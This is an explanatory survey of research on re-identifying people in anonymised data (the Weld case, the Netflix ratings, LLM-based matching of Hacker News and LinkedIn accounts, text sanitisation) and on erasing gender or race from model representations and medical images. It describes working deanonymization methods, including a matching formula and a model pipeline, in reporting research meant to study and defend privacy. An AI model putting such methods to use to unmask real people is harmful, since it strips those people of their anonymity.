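In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) argues that people have drawn overly strong conclusions from the Weld case. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population, so it could not show that Weld was the only man in his ZIP code with his birth date. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there, so the chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday was only 62%.

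That calculation overstates the doubt, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. About 35% of Cambridge's adults were not on the list. If the same was true of men Weld's age, Sweeney could not check about 61 of them, and the chance that at least one of those 61 shared his birthday was about 15%.

Barth-Jones also points out that the attack didn't need the voter list. Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Anyone could have looked for a record with those details. This makes Weld a poor example of the risk to an ordinary patient, but it shows that non-demographic fields can also identify someone. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Sweeney as saying that any unique combination of facts found in both a named and an unnamed dataset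 can identify a person.

Barth-Jones's case is stronger for releases prepared under later rules. Since 2003, the "Safe Harbor" provision of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has limited birth dates to the year and, in most places, ZIP codes to the first three digits. Under that rule, Weld would have shared his description with 7,299 other people. Sweeney told a federal advisory committee in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify about 0.04% of people in such data.

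In 2011 a US government office tested the Safe Harbor rule with a realistic attack. Its experts tried to match about 15,000 hospital records prepared under the rule to commercial data about named people. The hospital system checked the suspected matches against its own records and found that only two were correct, a rate of 0.013%. Under the experts' most cautious assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, the estimated risk rose to no more than 0.22%.

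This is good evidence that coarsening works against an attacker who starts with a list of demographic facts, but weaker evidence that it works against one who knows a particular patient's medical history, as newspaper readers knew Weld's. Barth-Jones warns that coarsening data to achieve k-anonymity can also distort the relationships between variables that medical researchers want to study, often without their noticing.

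### Netflix ratings

Coarsening becomes much harder when each record has many fields. Sixteen independent yes-or-no fields, each evenly split, would divide half a million people into groups of about seven or eight. Twenty such fields would produce more than a million combinations, so most people would have a combination to themselves. Film ratings have thousands of possible fields, one for each film, and somebody may know a person's rating for any of them.

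In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced names with numbers and kept the ratings and their dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program compares the known ratings with every record and calculates a score:

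Score = Σ wᵢ [exp(−|rᵢ − r′ᵢ|/1.5) + exp(−|dᵢ − d′ᵢ|/30)]

Here rᵢ and dᵢ are the rating and date that the attacker believes the person gave film i, and r′ᵢ and d′ᵢ are those in the record. (The paper prints the formula without the minus and absolute-value signs, but the method doesn't work without them.) A film whose rating and date both match exactly adds 2 before weighting. If the rating is one star off and the date is two weeks off, the film still adds 1.14, so small errors do little harm.

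The weight wᵢ is 1/log(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the best-scoring record only if it beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match, because the person sought may not be in the release, which left out most Netflix customers.

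Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by taking a few ratings from a record in the dataset, adding errors and trying to find the record again:

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, no dates, all films outside the 500 most rated | 84% |

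An attacker who knows nothing about a subscriber needs about 19 bits of information to pick out that person's record. Two dated ratings did not single out 32% of subscribers, but they left only about 3 bits to find, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely records. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported correctly that there was no match.

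There is much less evidence about named people. The researchers compared the Netflix release with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found two strong matches. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best, compared with a gap of no more than 2 for nearly all the other users. Netflix had not confirmed either match, and the researchers say their sample cannot be used to estimate the share of IMDb users an attacker could identify. They also inferred one man's politics from his ratings of two political films and guessed at his religious views. Those inferences could be wrong even if the record was his.

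The researchers had firmer evidence from two acquaintances who gave them their own Netflix histories. Netflix had told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find them in the data, partly because the company had altered it. The researchers found both acquaintances' records. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed from the supplied history in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

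k-anonymity could not have repaired this release without destroying most of its value. For most subscribers, even the most similar other record had less than half its films in common, counting every film that either person had rated. Making such records identical would mean deleting most of the ratings.

### Identifying people from what they write

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack requires data in a table. Forum posts contain the same kinds of clues, such as a job, a town or a favourite film, but until recently a person had to read the posts to find them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used large language models to find them instead.

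Their main experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches. Before the test, they removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. A model summarised each person's posts, and another converted the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the summaries are similar. For each LinkedIn profile, the program found the 100 closest forum accounts. A cheap model then chose the most likely match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The attacker could make fewer mistakes by accepting only matches with higher scores.

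Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a matching account whom the attacker correctly identifies.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching on 332 attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then checking by models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Recall was much lower when the models had less information. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles, then tried to match the profiles using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 90% precision, the attack matched 8.5% of all the users, 3.1% of those whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more in common.

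Lermen and colleagues also gave a model web access and asked it to identify the owners of 338 Hacker News profiles, again after removing direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and each profile cost $1 to $4. A smaller test used partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by Anthropic. The model gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but had no official answers to check them against.

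Most of these results probably overstate the risk to people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been less careful in their posts. Everyone in the main tests also had a matching account to find, which is often not true in practice. Suppose an attack picks the right account for 50% of people who have one in the pool, picks the wrong account for 1% of them, and picks an account for 1% of people who have none. If everyone has an account, 98% of the attack's matches are correct. If only one person in a hundred does, 33% are correct.

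Lermen and colleagues tested this problem on Reddit users and estimated that their attack could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a matching account. They tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low.

### What removing identifiers from text leaves behind

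Commercial privacy tools search text for names, addresses, dates and similar identifiers and mask them. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could still learn from text sanitised this way. They gave the attacker three facts from a person's original record, reworded so that simple text matching would not work. A search program found the sanitised record closest to those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original information that record still contained.

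One collection, MedQA, consisted of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams. To see whether the descriptions were still useful after being sanitised, the researchers also had a model use them to answer the exam questions.

| Treatment of the descriptions | Correct record found | Information still available | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft Azure's identifier removal | 79% | 74% | 67% |
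| Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o | 54% | 47% | 62% |

The search always returned a record and every person had one, so the rate of finding the correct record is both the precision and the recall. The often-quoted 74% for text cleaned by the Azure tool compares with 85% for untouched text, so the tool removed only about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise have learned. The exam patients are fictional and their descriptions may contain few names to remove, but the tool also left 74% available in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

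The rewriting method worked better because it looked for clues as well as identifiers. In each of three rounds, GPT-4o tried to guess eight attributes from the text, including age, occupation and location, and then rewrote the text to make guessing harder. Facts outside those eight categories could still identify the record.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of categories or other general rule can identify everything that should be deleted, because whether a passage is private depends on its context. It adds that a tool that deleted everything risky might leave almost no text.

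Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the patient descriptions with synthetic ones from a model trained under differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect the result. At their strictest setting, only 8% of the information remained available. Exam accuracy fell to 41%, slightly below the 44% the model scored with no patient descriptions.

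## Removing gender from word vectors and model representations

Language models represent words and texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. None of the numbers is labelled "gender", so there is no field to delete as there is in a patient record. Researchers have been trying to remove gender from such vectors since at least 2016, mainly so that software for tasks like screening CVs can't use it. Several of their methods passed the test they were designed for but failed a different one.

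### Deleting one direction

A word vector represents one word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Differences between vectors often match relationships between words. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gave roughly this result in 300-number vectors learned from Google News articles.

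To find where the vectors held gender, they took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the ten differences. The differences weren't exactly parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. (A direction here is a weighted mix of the 300 numbers.) If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, then a word's gender component is w·g, the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and g. The method subtracts this component from every word that isn't gendered by definition:

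w′ = w − (w·g)g

It then rescales the result to length 1. "Nurse" loses its gender component, while "queen" and "brother" keep theirs. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along g. Because "nurse" has no component along g, it is then exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that this holds for every neutralised word and every adjusted pair.

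They also noticed that gender could link neutral words to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information the neutralised vectors still contained. They used the original vectors to find the 500 words with the strongest female component and the 500 with the strongest male one, leaving out words gendered by definition. A clustering program, given no labels, then sorted the neutralised vectors of these 1,000 words into two groups by distance. The groups matched the original female and male lists with 92.5% accuracy.

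In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. They also ran both tests on a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number and then drops that number. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Zhao and colleagues' method |
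|---|---|---|
| Clustering, before and after removal | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier, before and after removal | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Deleting the gender direction g leaves gender information in word vectors because it hardly changes the distances between most words. The similarity of two unit word vectors w and v is w·v, and the part that depends on g is (w·g)(v·g). Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average gender component of 0.08 in 327 occupation words. For two such words, deleting g changes the similarity by about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can infer gender from these neighbours.

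The accuracies in the table apply to extreme words, such as "petite", "breastfeeding" and "burly", and would be lower for typical ones. Gonen and Goldberg's results for occupations are less extreme. The number of male-biased words among an occupation's nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.75 with the occupation's original gender component before Bolukbasi and colleagues' method was applied, and 0.61 afterwards.

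### Projecting again and again

One response is to keep deleting directions until none of those left reveals gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, w·x, and predicts "female" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Deleting the direction w makes the sum zero for every word, so the classifier gives every word the same prediction. INLP then trains a new linear classifier on the altered vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing.

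Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same altered vectors was still 85.0% accurate.

They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Each new classifier could still read gender after INLP had deleted the directions used by all the earlier ones. This shows that gender can be read along many different directions, but not that removing it requires deleting that many. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted only the direction that joins the average male vector to the average female one. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships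 between words less.

A tiny dataset in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the difference. Z is gender and A is an unrelated trait, each coded as +1 or −1. Each person's vector is (A, A + Z), so the four possible vectors are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2).

The linear classifier with the widest margin subtracts the first number from the second, which gives Z exactly. After INLP deletes that direction, both numbers equal A + Z/2, and the four people lie on a single line at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Gender can still be partly recovered, because a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four people correctly. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which moves everyone to zero and destroys A as well.

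The average positions of the two genders were (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differed only in the second number. Setting that number to zero would have removed gender in one step and kept A. INLP needed two rounds because the direction that best separates two groups is usually not the direction in which their averages differ.

### Removing every linear copy at once

Belrose and colleagues formalised this observation as a theorem. They define linear guardedness to mean that, for any convex loss (such as the log-loss that logistic regression minimises), no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. They prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean vector.

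If women and men have the same mean representation, a linear predictor of gender gives both groups the same average score, because its average score for a group is its score at the group's mean. When the loss is convex, replacing every score with that average never increases the average loss, so the predictor can't do better than one that gives everyone the same score.

Now suppose that the mean vector for women, μ₁, differs from the mean for men, μ₀. If a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and predicts the overall proportion of women, p, for everybody, the gradient of its log-loss with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). This isn't zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss below that of the constant prediction.

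Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between the vector X and the concept Z. If Z is 1 for women and 0 for men, then for each number Xᵢ in the vector

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

which is zero exactly when women's average for that number equals everyone's. Removing all linearly readable information therefore means making Cov(X, Z) = 0. Many edits do that. Belrose and colleagues derived the linear edit, with a constant shift, that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance, and named it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

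r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, Σ_XX^(−1/2), which rescales and mixes the vectors' coordinates so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along WΣ_XZ, the direction that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore whitens the data, removes one direction and undoes the whitening.

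In the four-person example, the covariance matrix Σ_XX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the covariances with gender are (0, 1). W then has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5, and the direction to delete is (−1, 2)/√5.

| Gender | Original | After whitening | After projection | After unwhitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
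| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

People who differed only in gender now have identical vectors, and both numbers equal A. The average squared distance moved is 1. Setting the second number to zero would increase that distance to 2, because it would also remove A from that number. LEACE preserves A there by using its correlation with the first number.

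LEACE still works when a vector encodes gender redundantly, provided the copies are linear. Suppose 100 numbers in a vector each contain gender plus their own noise. Deleting one number leaves 99 copies. But the difference between the average vector for women and the average vector for men is a single direction that involves all 100 numbers, so LEACE can make the two averages equal in every number in one step.

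The same applies to the textbook fairness example, in which a thousand weak features together identified a person's group 94% of the time. Each feature followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Once the means match, the two groups have identical distributions, so even a nonlinear classifier can do no better than guessing.

Linearly erasing a concept with k categories requires deleting at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues tested this on 18 parts of speech in the vectors of Google's 2018 language model BERT. LEACE deleted 17 of the 768 directions. After INLP had deleted 360 in 20 rounds, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

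They also removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the shares of women and men whose profession it predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that gender can still be predicted from the vectors within a single profession, even when it can't be predicted across the whole dataset.

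### What equal means leave behind

LEACE removes differences in averages, but two groups can have the same average and still have different distributions. Suppose one number in a vector is −1 or +1 for men and −3 or +3 for women, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are zero, so the number has zero covariance with gender and LEACE changes nothing. But checking whether the number is more than 2 away from zero still identifies everyone's gender correctly.

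A neural network can easily compute a number's distance from zero. A common component, the rectified linear unit, passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. If one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to x's distance from zero. That distance is 1 for every man and 3 for every woman, so a linear classifier in the next layer can identify gender perfectly. Similar but probably less tidy patterns, which only a nonlinear classifier can use, would explain how a neural network recovered gender from the word vectors after 35 rounds of INLP.

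The example also shows a limit of the theorem. A single threshold at +2 labels all of the men and half of the women correctly, so its accuracy is 75% if the groups are equally large, even though the data are linearly guarded. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. A logistic regression would predict 50% for everyone, so a tester who relied on it would miss the threshold rule.

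### Erasing at every layer

A large language model passes its vectors through dozens of layers, each with nonlinear steps. If a developer erases a concept at only one layer, later layers can turn any remaining nonlinear trace back into a form that a linear classifier can read.

Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They calculate the edit for the first layer's vectors, apply it, and run the next layer on the edited vectors. They then calculate a new edit from that layer's output and continue through the model. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so edits calculated in advance from the unaltered model might not fit the new vectors, and the concept could survive.

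The scrubbing experiments removed part-of-speech information, not gender. The table shows several models' text-prediction error after scrubbing, in bits per byte (lower is better). The control was to delete the same number of random directions. The experiments also tested SAL, an earlier method that equalises the means without making the smallest possible edit.

| Model | Unaltered | Random directions deleted | LEACE | SAL | Using word frequencies only |
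|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The random deletions did almost no harm, so these models clearly depend on the directions that encode parts of speech. But the size of the drop in performance is hard to interpret, because Pythia 12B did worse after LEACE than a program that predicts from token frequencies alone. Losing grammatical information can't explain that by itself. The edits probably also produced vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

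Scrubbing doesn't stop a layer from using nonlinear traces. It edits each layer's input, so a layer can still calculate a distance from zero, as in the example above, and act on it before the next edit. Belrose and colleagues also leave open what would happen if developers scrubbed a concept throughout training. The model might learn to encode it completely nonlinearly.

### Erasers for nonlinear classifiers

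To stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for both genders, including its spread and shape. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks. In each round, the method moves every vector towards the point where the current network assigns both genders equal probability. This stops the networks trained so far from predicting gender, but a new one might still do so using another pattern.

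Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide gender from every nonlinear adversary without damaging the vectors, unless its designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form, and the method would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove every smooth relationship between the vectors and gender. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a quantity named the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Ordinary covariance asks whether x itself rises or falls with gender. HSIC also covers functions of x, such as x². In the example with men at ±1 and women at ±3, x has no covariance with gender, but x² is 1 for every man and 9 for every woman, so HSIC is positive. With suitable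 functions, it is zero only if the vectors and gender are completely independent. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity between their gender labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people of the same gender tend to have similar vectors.

Obliviator trains a small neural network to reduce this quantity while keeping the new vectors closely related to the original ones. It then selects functions of the new vectors that retain as much other content as possible without covarying with gender, and repeats both steps. A developer who knows the intended task can also provide its labels, such as professions, to help preserve the relevant content.

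Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the same kind of biographies, 53.7% of which describe men. Nonlinear classifiers identified gender from BERT's original vectors with 99.4% accuracy. After the best earlier method was applied, their accuracy was still 8 percentage points above chance, or 14 points if BERT had received extra training on professions. Obliviator reduced it to close to chance in both cases. For the standard BERT vectors, the version of Obliviator that doesn't use profession labels took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, and two-thirds of that time was spent reducing accuracy from 60% to chance.

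Akbari and colleagues also found that probes can miss gender information that remains in the vectors. When they tried to erase gender with one larger network and no repeated steps, the accuracy of neural-network probes fell to chance, but another type of nonlinear classifier still identified gender about 80% of the time. The neural-network probes reached similar accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors, which showed that the information had remained in a form those probes had trouble learning. For their main results, the researchers therefore ran ten probes of two types and reported the highest accuracy.

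### How much of the task survives

Erasing a concept lowers accuracy on a task much more when the concept is closely tied to that task. Akbari and colleagues also removed race from vectors for tweets, using dialect as a proxy, and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the race classifier to 55% accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. They then made 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. The same degree of erasure now lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

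Some of that loss is unavoidable. In the unbalanced data, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time, so vectors that preserve sentiment perfectly must reveal dialect. Akbari and colleagues add that a skewed sample makes HSIC a worse estimate of how the two are related in general, so the eraser may also remove content it could have kept.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a cheaper way to remove gender. Their method trains two neural networks together. An encoder turns the original vector X into an erased vector E. A decoder receives E and the person's gender, C, and tries to reconstruct X. Training minimises

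average squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(E, C)

where λ sets the importance of erasure. Because the decoder receives gender separately, E doesn't need to contain it. But E does need everything else that helps to reconstruct X, so the training discourages the encoder from throwing other content away.

The authors prove that this is the right goal in an ideal case. If E is computed from X and is independent of C, then

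I(X; E) = H(X | C) − H(X | E, C)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once E and gender are known. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, that term is zero, and E keeps as much information about X as any gender-free vector can.

Simai and colleagues compared the two methods on four language models' representations of biographies. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with profession labels, which the new method doesn't use.

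| Source of the vectors | Accuracy at guessing gender | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The improvement is large, but the erasure isn't complete in every row. Always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time, so the LLaMA vectors still contain a noticeable amount of information about gender.

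The proof doesn't guarantee these results either. It applies to a perfectly trained system, and training on a finite sample may not produce one. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of professions. To see what happens when that assumption fails, Simai and colleagues generated artificial data from three hidden factors and gradually tied one of them to the concept they wanted to erase. Their probe's accuracy stayed at chance throughout. The other two factors remained almost fully recoverable, but the tied factor became harder to recover as its connection to the concept strengthened.

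## Patient attributes in medical images

Hospitals that share X-rays for research delete the patient's name and similar fields but keep the image. Radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks that predict race from the image alone. They use the race patients reported and treat it as a social category, not a biological one.

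They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Black patients in nine datasets.

| Images | Datasets | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other datasets |
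|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, Emory | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | One for training, two for testing | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | Emory | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | Digital Hand Atlas | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammograms | Emory | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients, but the hand and neck datasets had fewer than 1,000 patients each. The high scores on chest X-rays from other hospitals suggest that the networks weren't relying on the habits of one radiology department.

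### Looking for a single carrier

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the feature that revealed race. They tried to predict race from the likely features without the image, and from images with one of those features removed.

| What the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 |
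| Chest X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

None of these explanations accounts for an AUROC of 0.98. The bone test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could not check whether some bone remained visible after clipping. Disease may also matter more than the table indicates, since a network trained on X-rays with diseases balanced reached an AUROC of only 0.75. But balancing often means discarding images, so a smaller training set could explain part of the drop.

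Next they degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Models could still predict race after either filter. Some of the high-pass images were so altered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

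Cropping also failed to isolate the signal. When the researchers divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square had little effect on predictions of race. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Images of the lungs alone and images of everything except the lungs could both be used to predict race, though less well than complete images.

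After each deletion, the AUROC stayed above 0.5 (chance), so the rest of the image also contained information about race. The single-square test confirms this, since many squares each contain nearly all of that information.

A single cause can produce many copies of the same information. If technicians used slightly different exposure settings for different groups, the brightness of every square of the image would reveal the patient's group. Many weak causes can also add up. If each feature followed a bell curve and all were independent, about 270 features as uninformative as body-mass index would together give an AUROC of 0.98. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, so their tests rule out each explanation by itself but not many of them acting together.

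### What the signal might be

Part of the information about race in a chest X-ray is in its overall mix of greys. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels of each shade an X-ray contained and discarded their positions. A model given only these counts, which show no anatomy, still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77.

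Another part comes from how hospitals take the images. Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), found that technical settings affect how well models recognise race, and that correcting for them makes models less likely to miss disease in under-served groups. Sutariya and Petersen, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), report that the position from which the X-ray is taken is a major contributor.

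Models can also infer race from other patient characteristics. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart, from which networks can predict sex well but race poorly. When White and non-White patients in the training data had the same proportion of men, the AUROC for race was 0.57. As the researchers made the White patients increasingly male and the others increasingly female, it rose towards 0.84, the AUROC for recognising sex. The network had learned to recognise sex and used it as a proxy for race. Such shortcuts can't explain the X-ray results by themselves, because age, sex, disease and body size together gave Gichoya and colleagues an AUROC for race of only 0.65.

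### Whether diagnoses depend on it

A network that detects disease could also learn to identify race and diagnose some groups less accurately. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had already described networks that wrongly label ill patients from under-served groups as healthy. But Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that a network's internal features can reveal race even if its final layer gives no weight to it. They also found that some of the differences in error rates disappeared when they resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease.

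Later studies disagree about how much race matters to the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of networks and found that those whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in networks that diagnosed fluid around the lungs. Networks trained to hide demographic information had the smallest differences, on average, when tested on data from other hospitals.

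Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested dependence more directly by subtracting the part that race predicts linearly from several networks' X-ray embeddings. Before this, a linear classifier could tell Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83, but removing the signal lowered the average AUROC for detecting medical findings by only 0.0015. Removing the signal for heart failure, which was harder to read from the embeddings, lowered it by 0.018. Diagnostic performance differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, far more than removing race could account for.

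This is good evidence that linear diagnosis from these embeddings hardly depends on race, but weaker evidence about networks as a whole, because a nonlinear classifier could still identify race with an AUROC of 0.91 after the subtraction. Both findings could be correct, since Yang and colleagues trained entire networks differently and compared error rates, while Kim and colleagues edited finished embeddings and compared AUROCs.

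Simple changes to the images reduce the signal without removing it. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs before training diagnostic networks. On patients from another hospital, the AUROC for reading race from the networks' features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but it didn't fall on patients from the original hospital. These figures are much lower than 0.98 because the networks had learned to detect disease, not race. In *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), Wang, Kuo and colleagues rotated, stretched and distorted the training images, which made race harder to detect and reduced the racial disparity in error rates by about 5%.

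### What a diagnosis already reveals

Race is hard to remove partly because nobody knows all the features that encode it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attribute with one obvious proxy. A hospital releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that other researchers can detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. The proxy is the diagnosis that the hospital wants to share. Doctors often use chest tubes to drain the air, so a patient with a pneumothorax is much more likely to have one.

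He and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning whether a patient has a tube. Imputation means guessing from the diagnosis alone, which doesn't require the embedding. Conditional leakage is the additional information in the embedding that lets an attacker tell which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes.

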